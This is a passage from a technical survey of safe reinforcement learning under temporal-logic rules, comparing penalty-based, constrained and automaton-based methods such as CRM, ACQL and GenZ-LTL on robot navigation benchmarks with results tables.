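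A separate cost for each stage fixes this. With a limit of 2% in the first stage and zero in the second, the best policy always sets out and always takes the long route. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose constraints are temporal-logic formulas, instead adds the costs of all constraints with fixed weights and holds the sum under one limit, so an agent can break one rule more often if it breaks another less.

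Even the right multiplier may not lead the agent to the right policy. In a small example by Massiani and colleagues, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or jump into failure for a reward of 1. The best policy within the given risk limit is to jump with probability 0.1. With any penalty below 10, the best policy is to jump every time, and with any penalty above 10, it is to never jump. At exactly 10, every jump probability gives the same return, so the penalised agent might jump every time.

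Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, find the same problem in a harmless task. An agent moves between a base and two regions. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base, where it cannot stay for two steps in a row. Choosing at random between the two available moves in each place solves the task, but no choice of reward weights makes the agent prefer this policy. Suppose the reward is 1 for each step at the base and λ₁ or λ₂ for each step in the first or second region. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. If both equal 1, every policy gets the same reward.

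Their remedy is to make the multipliers part of the state. During training, the agent learns what to do for every combination of multiplier values. When the agent runs, each multiplier still rises while the agent spends too little time in the corresponding region and falls while it spends more than required, so the multiplier serves as a memory of the shortfall. The agent keeps switching between policies that visit different regions, and on average it meets the time requirement for each.

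Standard methods, which adjust the policy and the multipliers together during training, show the same switching but react slowly because the agent must relearn its behaviour each time. In one run, the multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 short training runs, and the policy changed only after about 390,000. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested their own method on a task where the agent had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions. All 100 runs met all four requirements.

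The two papers are compatible because they set different requirements. If the agent can satisfy an "until" rule with certainty, a finite penalty is enough, at least in theory. If the designer has to tolerate some risk, the best policy may be random, and no penalty makes it the only optimal one. The moving multipliers would help only with some such rules, because they guarantee only long-run averages. They would suit a patrol robot that can make up for a neglected region the next day, but not a robot that sets off an alarm as soon as it opens the storeroom without the key.

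A related family of methods stores the agent's accumulated cost in the state. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes one such method, by Sootla and colleagues, as applying an infinite penalty once the agent has exceeded its limit. The 2026 paper uses a bounded penalty because its proof requires values to stay finite. For an "until" rule with a limit of zero, the stored cost only shows whether the agent has broken the rule, which the automaton's failed stage already records.

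None of this shows that constrained methods work better than penalties in practice. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents trained with plain penalties met the constraints and did better than constrained algorithms such as CPO (constrained policy optimisation).

### Learning from a late reward

A well-sized penalty makes the correct behaviour optimal, but the agent still has to find that behaviour. It has to work out which of its earlier actions led to a reward or a penalty, a problem known as credit assignment. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the return for each environment state s, stage u and action a. After every move, it shifts the estimate towards

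r + γ · max q(s′, u′, a′)

where s′ and u′ are the new state and stage, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. If all estimates start at zero, the first successful episode changes only the estimate for the last move. Each further direct run carries the value back by one move. In the corridor with the distant key, the first of the 22 moves gets a positive estimate only on the 22nd such run. The penalty is one move from the start, so the robot learns about it almost at once.

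The stages add a difficulty of their own, because the same move in the same place can have opposite values. In the four-cell corridor, if a violation ends the episode, the true values in cell 1 are:

| Stage | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|
| waiting | 0.729 | −p |
| has key | 0.729 | 0.9 |

A table stores a separate estimate for each action in each cell and stage. A neural network that takes the cell and the stage as inputs may fail to separate the two stages, because it tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, and here the inputs differ only in the stage. A large p makes this worse, because the network has to fit a bigger difference between the two stages' estimates for going right.

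Ending the episode on a violation also leaves the agent with little experience of the later stages. A robot that moves at random from the start of the long corridor has the wet floor one cell to its right and the key ten cells to its left, so it reaches the key first in one episode out of eleven. If a task had three such stages in a row, the robot would complete all three in one episode out of 1,331. If the episode continued after a violation, the robot would still learn to navigate the rest of the building.

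In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives*, Kantaros and Wang (2024) attribute the slow training of most logic-based methods to these sparse rewards and to random exploration of a product state space that grows with the task. They warn that adding rewards for subgoals can leave the agent with a policy that no longer has the best chance of satisfying the formula. They keep the rewards as they are and change how the agent explores. When the agent would normally try a random action, it sometimes takes one that is likely to bring it closer to acceptance, according to the automaton and a rough learned model of the environment.

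Storing more in the state, such as the exact accumulated cost, can also help. According to *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), an agent with this information can identify more precisely which actions caused a violation.

### Reusing each step in every stage

The automaton also lets the learner learn more from each move. Suppose the robot steps from cell 1 onto the wet floor without the key. An ordinary learner records only that going right in the waiting stage incurs the penalty p. But because the designer has supplied the automaton, the learner can also compute what the same move would have led to in any other stage. With the key, the move would have incurred no penalty and left the robot one step from the exit.

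Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines, or CRM. After each real move from s to s′, the learner looks up the next stage and reward that the machine would have given from every stage, and learns from all of these experiences. With a table of estimates, CRM still converges to an optimal policy, because each invented experience has the same transition probabilities as a real one. QRM, an earlier version from 2018, trains a separate set of estimates for each stage. The two are identical with tables, but with neural networks, CRM needed one network with three layers of 1,024 units to match QRM's separate networks with six layers of 64 units each, which fits the concern about opposite values in neighbouring stages.

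CRM assumes that the stage does not affect how the environment behaves. The robot can cross a wet floor with or without the key, so a violation teaches it how to cross the floor later. But if the robot pushes against a locked door without the key, it learns nothing about the room behind the door. Ending episodes on a violation also reduces CRM's benefit, because the robot never makes the moves that would follow.

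Toro Icarte and colleagues tested CRM on tasks that included a changing avoid set. In a simulated box of moving coloured balls, the agent had to touch a red, a green and a blue ball in that order, and it failed if it touched any ball other than the next one. CRM learned better policies than a learner that used the product state alone. The gap was also large in grid worlds, especially when the agent had to learn many tasks at once.

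The clearest difference came from a simulated running robot that earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points. With CRM, it completed nine laps per episode on average. Without it, the robot was no better than random after 30 million steps. In a second task, the robot had to pass four points in a row and earned its reward only at a fifth. CRM helped little and unreliably there. Imagining a later stage is useful only if the robot sometimes happens to do what that stage rewards, which doesn't happen if it never gets far from the start.

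### Paying for partial progress

In that second task, a method that rewarded the robot for each point it passed did best. With such rewards, the designer must decide how much a subgoal should count against a violation. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) lists this trade-off among the reasons why these rewards are hard to set by hand. The paper's language can attach a prohibition to one part of a task, so the corridor becomes "achieve key ensuring avoid wet; achieve exit". A compiler turns this into an automaton that also stores how well the agent has met each requirement so far. The final reward is based on the smallest of these margins, so success at a subgoal cannot make up for a violation. The compiler adds partial credit for unfinished tasks, and the trained agents succeeded at least 97% of the time on every task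 in the paper's benchmark.

Another option is potential-based shaping, in which the designer gives each state a number Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move. If all terminal states have the same Φ, these additions sum to a fixed amount over an episode, so the optimal policies do not change. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute Φ automatically from the reward machine. But because all terminal states must have the same Φ, the bonus for entering one is as large for failure as for success. In their example, an agent must deliver coffee without breaking any decorations, and it receives a bonus of 0.9 or 1.0 when it breaks one. A careful agent gets the same total bonus in small amounts, plus the delivery reward, so it still does better overall, but the bonus is misleading early in training.

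Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2025), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the rewards for progress during training. In their example, an agent on a grid has 25 steps to collect an orange flag and a blue flag, in either order, without touching a yellow one. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Each stage has a distance to acceptance, which is 2 at the start, 1 with one flag and 0 with both. One design rewards the agent each time this distance falls. A second design also penalizes the agent for every step on which it stays in the same stage. The table gives the returns of three policies.

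| Policy | Progress only | Progress and charge | Progress only, after one update | Progress and charge, after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the near blue flag in 10 steps, then runs out of time | 0.39 | −1.15 | 0.39 | −0.52 |
| Takes the orange flag after 16 steps and another blue one 4 steps later | 0.34 | −1.33 | 13.85 | 12.97 |
| Walks straight to the yellow flag in 5 steps | 0 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.35 |

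Before the update, neither design ranks the successful policy first. With the charge, the policy that breaks the rule ranks first, because touching the yellow flag ends the episode and stops the charges. A penalty of 1 for touching it would be enough to rank that policy last, but the agent would still prefer reaching the near flag to completing the whole task.

The update happens when the agent completes the task too rarely. It adds a large number, here 100, to the distance of every stage that is no closer to acceptance than the best stage the agent has reached. The last flag is then worth 101, and the successful policy ranks first under both designs. Kwon and colleagues prove that a finite number of updates is always enough if the added number is large enough.

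However, their guarantee does not limit the risk of a violation. It measures a policy by the best stage the policy can reach with nonzero probability, so a policy that usually touches the yellow flag and occasionally finishes counts as fully successful. Raising the reward for finishing also doesn't make the agent more careful when it chooses between two routes to the finish, because the value of both rises in proportion. With γ = 0.9 and no penalty, the agent still gains by taking a 65% risk of a violation to save ten steps.

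Kwon and colleagues compared their rewards with CRM, QRM and a related method in four environments, with ten trials for each method. Their agents generally learned faster and completed the task more often. The advantage was clearest where part of the task was impossible and the other methods learned little. The exception was an office grid with unreliable movement, where CRM and QRM did better, possibly because the adaptive agent settled on a nearby coffee machine that made the rest of its route longer. All the CRM and QRM agents used potential-based shaping, which Toro Icarte and colleagues had found helped in grid worlds but not in continuous environments. Two of the four environments were continuous, so CRM without shaping might have come closer to their agents' performance in those two.

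## A robot test with an obstacle that disappears after the first goal

The right penalty on the failed stage makes obeying the rule the best policy, but a robot still has to learn that policy from experience. Manganaris and colleagues tested how well simulated robots learn when a prohibition is lifted partway through a task. The robot has to reach a first goal without entering a certain region, then go on to a second goal. After reaching the first goal, it may enter the region.

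The researchers compared their method, Automaton Constrained Q-Learning (ACQL), with two others. One gives a penalty of −1,000 for each step in the forbidden region, and the other ends the episode as soon as the robot breaks the rule. All three methods track the task with an automaton, so the experiment compares different uses of the same kind of memory.

### What ACQL takes from the automaton

Manganaris and colleagues explain the method with a slightly larger task: reach goal 1 or goal 2 without entering an unsafe region, then reach goal 3. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ mean that the robot is at the corresponding goal, and p₄ that it is in the region, the formula is

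¬p₄ U ((p₁ ∨ p₂) ∧ X F p₃)

The operator X means "from the next step on", so the robot must visit goal 3 after it visits goal 1 or 2. A translation program turns the formula into an automaton with four stages.

| Stage | What moves the task on | What makes it fail | Safety condition | Current subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ (start) | p₁ or p₂, without p₄ | p₄ | ¬p₄ | goals 1 and 2 |
| q₁ | p₃ | nothing | none | goal 3 |
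| q₂ (accepting) | nothing | nothing | none | goal 3 |
| q₃ (failure) | nothing | already failed | ¬p₄ | none |

The safety conditions come from the recipe for avoid sets. Only q₀ has a transition to failure, so the rule "not p₄" applies there and nothing applies in q₁ or q₂. (Manganaris and colleagues give the failure state the condition ¬p₄ as well, for completeness.)

To find the subgoals, ACQL ignores the failing transitions and checks what the others require. Moving from q₀ to q₁ requires p₁ or p₂, and moving from q₁ to q₂ requires p₃. The accepting stage keeps goal 3 in its list of subgoals so that the robot has a position to stay at. The designer still has to mark which propositions are subgoals and give the position of each.

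This automaton would fail a robot that reached goal 1 inside the unsafe region, whereas the formula, under the usual definition of "until", only requires the robot to avoid the region before the step when it reaches the goal. This difference disappears if the goals lie outside the region.

At each step, the robot observes the environment state, the stage and the list of current subgoals. It earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends near the final goal after completing the task, and nothing before that. Its safety margin is a separate number c, the robustness of the current stage's safety condition. In q₀, c could be the distance to the edge of the region, counted as negative when the robot is inside it.

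### The worst moment ahead

ACQL learns two functions. Qʳ estimates the discounted return of each action, as in ordinary Q-learning. Qᶜ estimates the worst-case safety value, which is the lowest margin c that the robot will reach from now on. The robot chooses the action with the highest Qʳ among those whose Qᶜ is above zero. If no action has a Qᶜ above zero, it takes the one with the highest Qᶜ.

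This rule excludes any action with a negative safety value, however much reward it would bring. A finite penalty doesn't guarantee this, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. The worst-case value also covers the case where the drone is moving too fast to stop before a closed zone. The drone's current margin is positive, but its lowest future margin is negative whatever it does.

The learner updates Qᶜ from one step to the next, much as it does Qʳ. After each move it shifts its estimate towards

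γ_c · min(c, Qᶜ(s′, a′)) + (1 − γ_c) · c

where s′ is the new state (including the stage), a′ is the action the robot would choose there, and γ_c is a discount factor for safety. With γ_c = 1, the target is simply the smaller of the present margin and the worst margin expected later. With a lower γ_c, the present margin counts for more.

Suppose a robot is heading straight for the region, and its margin is 0.6, then 0.3, then −0.2. With γ_c = 1, the worst-case value is −0.2 at all three points. With γ_c = 0.8, it is +0.04 two moves before the violation, −0.10 one move before, and −0.2 inside the region. The positive value would therefore classify the robot as safe two moves before the violation.

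Manganaris and colleagues still start training at γ_c = 0.80, because the discount makes the estimates settle, and raise it during training. With their usual settings, γ_c reaches 0.97 after one update period and then stays at 0.98. The margins determine how far ahead the robot can detect a violation. If the margin is constant until the violation, and the robot then enters the forbidden region by the same amount, the value is negative starting 3 moves before the violation at γ_c = 0.80 and 34 moves before it at 0.98.

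The method has a convergence proof, whose conditions are:

- The states and actions are finite in number, and the learner updates every combination infinitely often.
- Every state has at least one action that counts as safe.
- The learning rates shrink at different speeds, so that Qᶜ adapts fastest, Qʳ more slowly and γ_c slowest of all.
- γ_c approaches 1.

In the experiments, neural networks handle continuous positions, and γ_c stops at 0.98 because the safety estimates became inaccurate without a cap. The proof therefore supports the design of the method but doesn't guarantee that the trained robots are safe. It also doesn't cover behaviour during training, when the robot takes a random action 10% of the time without consulting either function.

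The formal constraint requires the expected lowest margin to be above zero. This is a hard limit when the outcome of each action is certain, but it does not keep the risk of a violation low when the robot's movement is unreliable. Suppose a crossing ends with a lowest margin of 0.5 if all goes well and −0.5 if the robot slips, which happens 2% of the time. The expected value is 0.48, so the crossing satisfies the constraint, and it would still do so if the robot slipped 49% of the time.

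The update can be even more optimistic than the constraint, because it averages over later outcomes before comparing them with the present margin. Suppose the margin is 0.1 now and 1 at the next step, and then either stays at 1 (90%) or falls to −1 (10%). The expected lowest margin is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.01, which is unsafe. But with γ_c = 1, the update assigns the next state a value of 0.8 and the present state the smaller of 0.1 and 0.8, so the present state counts as safe. This does not happen when moves are deterministic.

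### Turning failed attempts into successes

As in the corridor with the distant key, the reward for finishing comes late, and a robot that never completes the task never receives it. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to learn from failed attempts. The learner takes an attempt that missed its goal, replaces the recorded goal with a place the robot did reach, and recomputes the rewards. The technique works with any off-policy algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions its current policy would not choose.

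Suppose the robot sets out for goal 1 in the north-east corner of a field and spends the last 200 steps of the episode in the south-west corner. The original record contains no reward. The new version replaces the subgoal with the south-west corner, so the robot earns a reward of 1 for each of those 200 steps. The network takes the subgoal as an input, so what the robot learns about reaching one corner can also help it reach other places.

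There are several ways to choose the substitute goal. *GCHR* (2025), a paper on goal-directed learning, gives the final state of the attempt and a random later state as examples. ACQL uses the final state and replaces one subgoal with it at every step of the record.

Relabelling can only use places the robot has already visited. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that random exploration becomes exponentially less likely to reach the real goal as the distance grows, leaving the robot only failures to learn from. Manganaris and colleagues place the subgoals at random positions in each training episode, so the robot practises many routes. They found this necessary for stable training with relabelling.

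Relabelling suits a changing prohibition because ACQL keeps reward and safety separate. If the robot drives through the forbidden region and ends up somewhere useful, the relabelled record counts as a success at reaching that place, but the negative margins along the way are unchanged. Qʳ can then learn the route, while Qᶜ can learn that it is forbidden at this stage. Episodes also run for the full 1,000 steps, even after a violation.

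The same move can have opposite values in different stages, so ACQL gives the network separate output layers, or heads, on top of a shared layer, with one head for each distinct safety condition. In the example with three goals, q₀ and q₃ share a head for "not p₄", and q₁ and q₂ share one for "no restriction". Stages with different goals can share a head because the network already receives the goal as an input. A delivery round with ten stops and one temporary closure would need two heads.

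### The robots and the tasks

The experiments used three simulated robots: a point that moves in a plane, a quadcopter and a four-legged "ant" with eight joints. Each robot chose among moves in a few fixed directions. For the ant, these moves were walking policies that Manganaris and colleagues had already trained for 50 million steps. The environments were open spaces where the forbidden region existed only in the task specification, so a robot could move through it and only the feedback would signal the violation.

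There were five tasks:

- Sequence: visit goal 1, then goal 2.
- Both goals: visit the two goals in either order.
- Fixed obstacle: visit one goal and never enter the region.
- Disappearing obstacle: stay out of the region until goal 1, then visit goal 2.
- Loop: keep visiting the two goals in turn and never enter the region.

For each robot, task and method, they trained five policies with different random seeds for 5 million steps each, then tested each policy in 16 episodes of 1,000 steps. An episode counted as a success if the robot satisfied the whole specification. For the loop, one complete round without a violation was enough.

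The penalty baseline was the method from *The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021). It learns a separate policy, called an option, for reaching each subgoal, and a planner uses the automaton to decide which option to run next. Rule violations are penalized in each option's reward. Each option got its own 5 million training steps.

The other baseline was CRM, the reward-machine method that reuses each move in every stage, with potential-based shaping added. It treated the failure state as the end of the episode. Each table cell gives the success rates in percent for the point, quadcopter and ant, in that order.

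| Task | ACQL | Options with a penalty of −1,000 | CRM, episode ends on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 83.8, 100, 98.8 | 98.8, 98.8, 91.2 | 0, 0, 1.2 |
| Both goals | 98.8, 92.5, 98.8 | 100, 92.5, 76.2 | 61.3, 0, 2.5 |
| Fixed obstacle | 100, 95.0, 85.0 | 0, 15.0, 8.8 | 3.8, 2.5, 3.8 |
| Disappearing obstacle | 60.0, 97.5, 87.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 2.5, 0, 0 |
| Loop | 62.5, 82.5, 77.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

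On the disappearing obstacle, ACQL succeeded in most episodes and the baselines almost never did. However, ACQL's results were inconsistent on the point robot, the simplest of the three. Its success rate there was 60.0%, with a standard deviation of 54.8 over five seeds, which is only possible if three seeds succeeded in every episode and two failed in every episode. The rewards fit this split, at about 876 in each of the three successful runs and zero in the other two. We can't tell from these figures whether the two failed policies entered the forbidden region or only failed to reach the goals.

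The ant followed the rule in 87.5% of episodes but was slow. On average it spent 193 of the 1,000 steps near the final goal, compared with 556 in the sequence task, which had no obstacle.

### Why the baselines failed

The baselines also did badly with the fixed obstacle, so the change in the avoid set cannot be the main reason they failed. CRM rarely succeeded even in the open field, except that the point robot succeeded 61.3% of the time when it could visit the goals in any order. CRM's near-zero scores with obstacles are therefore weak evidence about whether ending the episode is a good way to enforce a rule. The shaping may also have been a poor choice, since it had not helped CRM in earlier continuous environments.

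The options did well without obstacles, so they are the more informative comparison. In the basic version of their framework, Araki and colleagues attach the safety cost to places in the environment, and an option has no information about the stage of the task. The region would therefore still carry that cost after the first goal. Araki and colleagues have an extension for more general rules, but their experiments use only rules that hold throughout the task.

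But not knowing the stage does not explain a success rate of zero. Unless the second goal lies inside the region, a robot that avoids the region for the entire episode also satisfies the formula, though it may take a longer route than necessary. An option that had properly learned to avoid the region would therefore have passed the test.

The failure is also hard to explain by the size of the penalty alone. A penalty of −1,000 per step should be large enough to make the detour worthwhile, and the theorem of Massiani and colleagues suggests that an optimal policy in a deterministic environment will behave safely if the penalty is large enough. The options were evidently far from optimal, so the result is evidence about learning from a large penalty, not about what a penalty can express. Manganaris and colleagues took the −1,000 from the existing implementation and report no other value, so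 a smaller penalty might have worked better.

ACQL's success rates show that it obeyed the prohibition while it was in force and then completed the task. They don't show that it used the region once this was allowed, since a robot can succeed without ever entering it. One could test this by training ACQL on the same two goals with a permanent obstacle and comparing how soon the robots arrive. None of the five tasks adds a prohibition partway through, unlike the muddy yard example, where the carpet becomes forbidden.

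### How much is due to the logic?

Two ablations, experiments that each remove one part of a method, help separate the effects of those parts. In the first, Manganaris and colleagues removed the relabelling, so the robot learned only from the reward for completing the task. Average success over all tasks except the loop fell from 91.5% to 12.9%.

In the second, they replaced the worst-case value with the usual constrained decision process. The robot received a positive cost for violations, learned to predict the discounted sum of future costs, and had to choose actions that kept this predicted sum below a limit. They tried limits of 0, 10, 40 and 60 and reported the best result. On the tasks with obstacles, the success rate was 4.6%, compared with 75.4% for the full method.

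The 75.4% is hard to reconcile with the main results, where ACQL averages 87.5% over the fixed and disappearing obstacles, or 83.1% with the loop included. All three averages are far above 4.6%. The next table adds the baselines, with averages calculated from their results on the individual tasks.

| Method | Relabelling | How it handles violations | Success without the loop task | Success on obstacle tasks |
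|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACQL | yes | worst-case value | 91.5% | 75.4% |
| ACQL without relabelling | no | worst-case value | 12.9% | not reported |
| ACQL with summed costs | yes | limit on total cost | not reported | 4.6% |
| Options | no | penalty of −1,000 | 48.4% | 4.0% |
| CRM | no | episode ends | 6.5% | 2.1% |

Every method in the table has an automaton, but only one does well on the obstacle tasks. Without relabelling, ACQL does worse overall than the options method. When it sums costs instead of using the worst-case value, it does no better on obstacles than the penalty method. The automaton alone therefore explains little of the success, and both relabelling and the worst-case value seem necessary.

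Manganaris and colleagues attribute the failure of summed costs to the difficulty of predicting them. To estimate a sum, the network has to predict how long the robot will stay in the region and how often it will return. For a rule that a single step can break, it only has to predict whether the lowest margin is positive or negative. The limit on the sum also causes trouble, because a limit of 40 permits some violations, while with a limit of 0 the slightest overestimate makes a safe action look forbidden.

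This is a good argument against adding up costs at every step in the region, but a designer can also limit the probability of breaking the rule by assigning a single cost of 1 on entry to the failure state. That cost would also rank a 49% probability of slipping as worse than a 2% probability, whereas the "above zero" test accepts both. The ablation does not include this version. It also omits relabelling combined with an ordinary penalty on the failure state, which would test most directly whether penalties are the problem.

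No experiment removed the automaton, and it's not obvious what should replace it. The robot needs some record of whether it has reached the first goal. For the disappearing obstacle, a programmer could supply one bit of memory, a subgoal for each value of the bit, and a rule that the region is closed while the bit is zero. ACQL could then run exactly as before. With the formula, software derives all of this, including the list of subgoals used for relabelling and the margin used in the safety function. This is convenient when tasks are long or change often, but it helps only a little here because the automaton has only a few stages.

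### The robot arm and the remaining limits

Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy for a real six-joint robot arm, which had to move its end through three positions in a storage cabinet, in order, without entering the wall or the table. The policy succeeded in all 16 test episodes in simulation, where the cabinet exactly matched the real one, and then succeeded on the real arm. The wall and the table were forbidden throughout, so the real-arm test covered ordered subgoals and a fixed constraint, but the disappearing obstacle was tested only in simulation.

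ACQL cannot handle every formula because it requires a deterministic Büchi automaton, and some requirements cannot be expressed as one. An example is the requirement that the robot eventually enter its dock and stay there forever. Manganaris and colleagues also list partial observability and differences between simulation and reality as open problems.

Another limit they name is that the estimate of future reward covers only the current subgoals. In the three-goal example, the robot in the first stage compares the values of reaching goal 1 and goal 2 and chooses the better one. If goal 1 is slightly closer but goal 2 is on the way to goal 3, the robot goes to goal 1 and then has to make the longer trip.

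## Coloured zones: a new set of forbidden regions at every step

Manganaris and colleagues trained a separate policy for every task, so a new rule would have required another 5 million training steps. A robot that takes instructions from people has to start on a new rule at once. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) trained one agent to follow formulas in general, then tested it on formulas it had not seen in training. Its largest set contains about 10³⁹ tasks, too many for a designer to choose penalties for each.

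Many of the tests in this line of research have the form "not green until blue, then not red until yellow":

¬green U (blue ∧ (¬red U yellow))

The colours stand for zones on a floor. When the robot reaches a blue zone, it may now enter green zones but must stay out of red ones. The same event lifts one prohibition and imposes another, which did not happen in any of the ACQL tasks. *DeepLTL* (2024) generates tests of this form by filling the four places with random propositions.

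### The letter grid and the coloured floor

Vaezipoor and colleagues also introduced the two worlds used to compare most of these methods. LetterWorld is a 7 × 7 grid with twelve letters, each in two random cells. The agent sees the whole grid and moves one cell at a time. If it leaves the grid on one side, it comes back on the other. Letters fill almost half of the cells, so the agent often has to go around them.

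In ZoneEnv, a robot drives over a floor with eight circular zones, two of each of four colours. *Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026), a benchmark that runs six methods under the same conditions, uses a floor of 6.6 by 6.6 metres and zones with a radius of 0.4 metres. The robot controls its forward force and its turning. For each colour, a simulated LiDAR sensor measures how near the closest zone of that colour is in each of 16 directions. The zones don't overlap, and the robot can drive into them.

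Both worlds change their layout in every episode, so an agent can't learn a route by heart.

### Four ways to carry the avoid set

After every step, LTL2Action uses a procedure called progression to rewrite the formula so that it describes what remains to be done, given the labels the agent has just observed. On open ground, the example formula stays the same. If the robot enters a green zone, the formula becomes "false". If it enters a blue zone, the formula becomes ¬red U yellow, which no longer forbids green. A neural network converts the remaining formula into numbers for the policy. Progression only signals success when the formula becomes "true", which never happens for an endless task such as patrolling, so LTL2Action doesn't support such tasks.

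GCRL-LTL, which Qiu, Mao and Zhu proposed in 2023, trains a policy only to reach single propositions, such as "blue". Given a formula, it builds the automaton, lists the paths to acceptance and scores each path by summing the negative logarithms of its subgoals' estimated values. If a goal n steps away has a value of about γⁿ, this score is proportional to the route's length, so the method picks the shortest route.

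GCRL-LTL trains its policy without using the avoid set. When the agent runs and the estimated value of reaching a forbidden colour is high, meaning the colour is close, the method blocks the action that the policy would take to reach it. Jackermeier and colleagues call this a heuristic. The agent may still have other actions available that lead into the zone.

DeepLTL gives the policy a list of reach and avoid sets. For the example, the list is (reach blue, avoid green), (reach yellow, avoid red). The agent trains on random lists that grow longer as it improves, and is given no formulas during training. Because the policy receives the whole list, it can plan for red being forbidden after blue, for instance by choosing a blue zone from which it can reach yellow without crossing red.

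RAD-embeddings, a 2024 method by Yalcinkaya and colleagues, first trains a network to encode combinations of finite automata as lists of numbers, then trains a policy that takes these numbers as input.

Guo and colleagues object that none of the four methods treats safety as a separate constraint in training. DeepLTL, for example, gives the agent a negative reward when it violates the task. Its results therefore help to show how well an ordinary penalty works when combined with a memory derived from logic.

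### GenZ-LTL, step by step

GenZ-LTL, a method by Guo and colleagues, trains on one subgoal at a time. Each subgoal has one label to reach and a set of labels to avoid, such as "reach blue, avoid green and red". With four colours that don't overlap, there are four possible targets and, for each, eight combinations of the other three colours to avoid, which makes 32 subgoals.

During training, the program draws a subgoal at random. When the agent reaches the target, it receives a reward of 1 and a new subgoal, and continues from where it is. A violation ends the episode. The new subgoal never targets or forbids the colour the agent is standing in, so the agent cannot succeed or fail before it moves.

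**The hard constraint.** The agent also receives a safety signal h, which is 1 in a forbidden zone and −1 elsewhere. Like ACQL, GenZ-LTL learns a worst-case value instead of a sum of costs, but the sign is reversed, so its value V_h is the highest h from now on. Guo and colleagues want V_h to be at most zero wherever a safe policy exists, and as low as possible where none does. They argue for a hard constraint because no later success can repair a violation.

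The algorithm enforces the constraint with a multiplier λ, as in a constrained decision process, but here a network computes λ from the robot's state and subgoal. During training, the "hard" constraint is therefore a penalty that the algorithm sets separately for each state and subgoal. This helps in cases like the robot on the slippery route, where a single penalty was too small for one stage and too large for another.

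As with ACQL, the threshold of zero applies to an average, so if the robot's movements were unreliable, the threshold would allow any risk of a violation below one half.

**Merged sensor readings.** Once the subgoal is fixed, a zone's colour matters only because it determines whether the robot should reach, avoid or ignore the zone. GenZ-LTL therefore replaces the separate colour readings with one "reach" reading and one "avoid" reading in each direction. Suppose the nearest blue zone in some direction is 2.0 metres away, the nearest green zone 1.2 metres and the nearest red zone 0.7 metres. If the subgoal is to reach blue and avoid green and red, the merged readings are 2.0 for "reach" and 0.7 for "avoid". In LetterWorld, the program marks each cell as "reach", "avoid" or "neutral".

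A change in the avoid set then changes what the robot perceives. When the robot reaches blue in the example task, the green zones disappear from its "avoid" readings and the red zones appear in them, so the policy needs no input for the stage. In the corridor, a network had to learn opposite values for inputs that differed only in the stage, whereas here the inputs for the two stages are quite different.

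Merging also keeps the input small. Without merging, the subgoal code that Guo and colleagues describe takes k + 2ᵏ bits for k propositions, which is 20 bits for four colours and 1,034 for ten. But merging works only if the observation has a separate part for each proposition and these parts are all of the same kind. Someone also has to write the merging rule for each type of sensor. Jackermeier and colleagues could not use merging in a simulated warehouse where one proposition is that the robot is carrying a crate.

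When the trained agent receives a new formula, a program translates it into a Büchi automaton and lists the subgoals that would advance the task from the current stage. The agent picks the subgoal with the highest V_r − λV_h, where V_r is the expected return, and pursues it until the stage changes, then chooses again.

Some subgoals are impossible, and the agent can't always know this in advance. In the task ¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta), the robot may go either to a place that is both blue and green or to a magenta zone. If no blue and green zones overlap, the robot can search for such a place forever. GenZ-LTL sets a time limit, based on the longest time that any subgoal took at the end of training. When the limit passes, the robot drops the subgoal and tries the best remaining one. It can switch without having broken a rule, because yellow was also forbidden during the failed attempt.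 Guo and colleagues arranged layouts in which the blue and green zones were closest to the robot. The earlier methods got stuck there, while GenZ-LTL moved on to magenta.

### Results on unseen formulas

Guo and colleagues trained each method for 15 million steps with five random seeds and ran 100 episodes per seed on every formula. Each world had four formulas from earlier work and four harder ones with longer sequences and more prohibitions. Each table cell gives the success rate, then the violation rate, in percent. In the remaining episodes, the agent neither finished nor broke the rule.

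| Method | Letters, earlier formulas | Letters, harder formulas | Zones, earlier formulas | Zones, harder formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 62, 7 | 24, 20 | 57, 17 | 12, 17 |
| GCRL-LTL | 87, 3 | 65, 11 | 88, 5 | 70, 9 |
| DeepLTL | 87, 0 | 76, 1 | 91, 4 | 87, 3 |
| RAD-embeddings | 90, 4 | 82, 7 | 94, 4 | 70, 0 |
| GenZ-LTL | 98, 0 | 95, 0 | 99, 1 | 98, 1 |

GenZ-LTL does best throughout, and its lead grows on the harder formulas. (The last pair for LTL2Action is the average that Guo and colleagues report, but their results for the four individual formulas average 16% and 13%.) The two rates need to be read together because a robot that stays put breaks no rules. RAD-embeddings, for example, almost never broke a rule on the harder zone tasks but left about 30% of them unfinished.

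The violation rates for the harder zone tasks understate the differences between the methods, because three of the four formulas begin with "eventually", as in F(blue ∧ (¬yellow U …)). A robot that enters yellow too early in such a task can return to blue and start again, so no single mistake makes the formula impossible to satisfy. DeepLTL has no violations on those three tasks.

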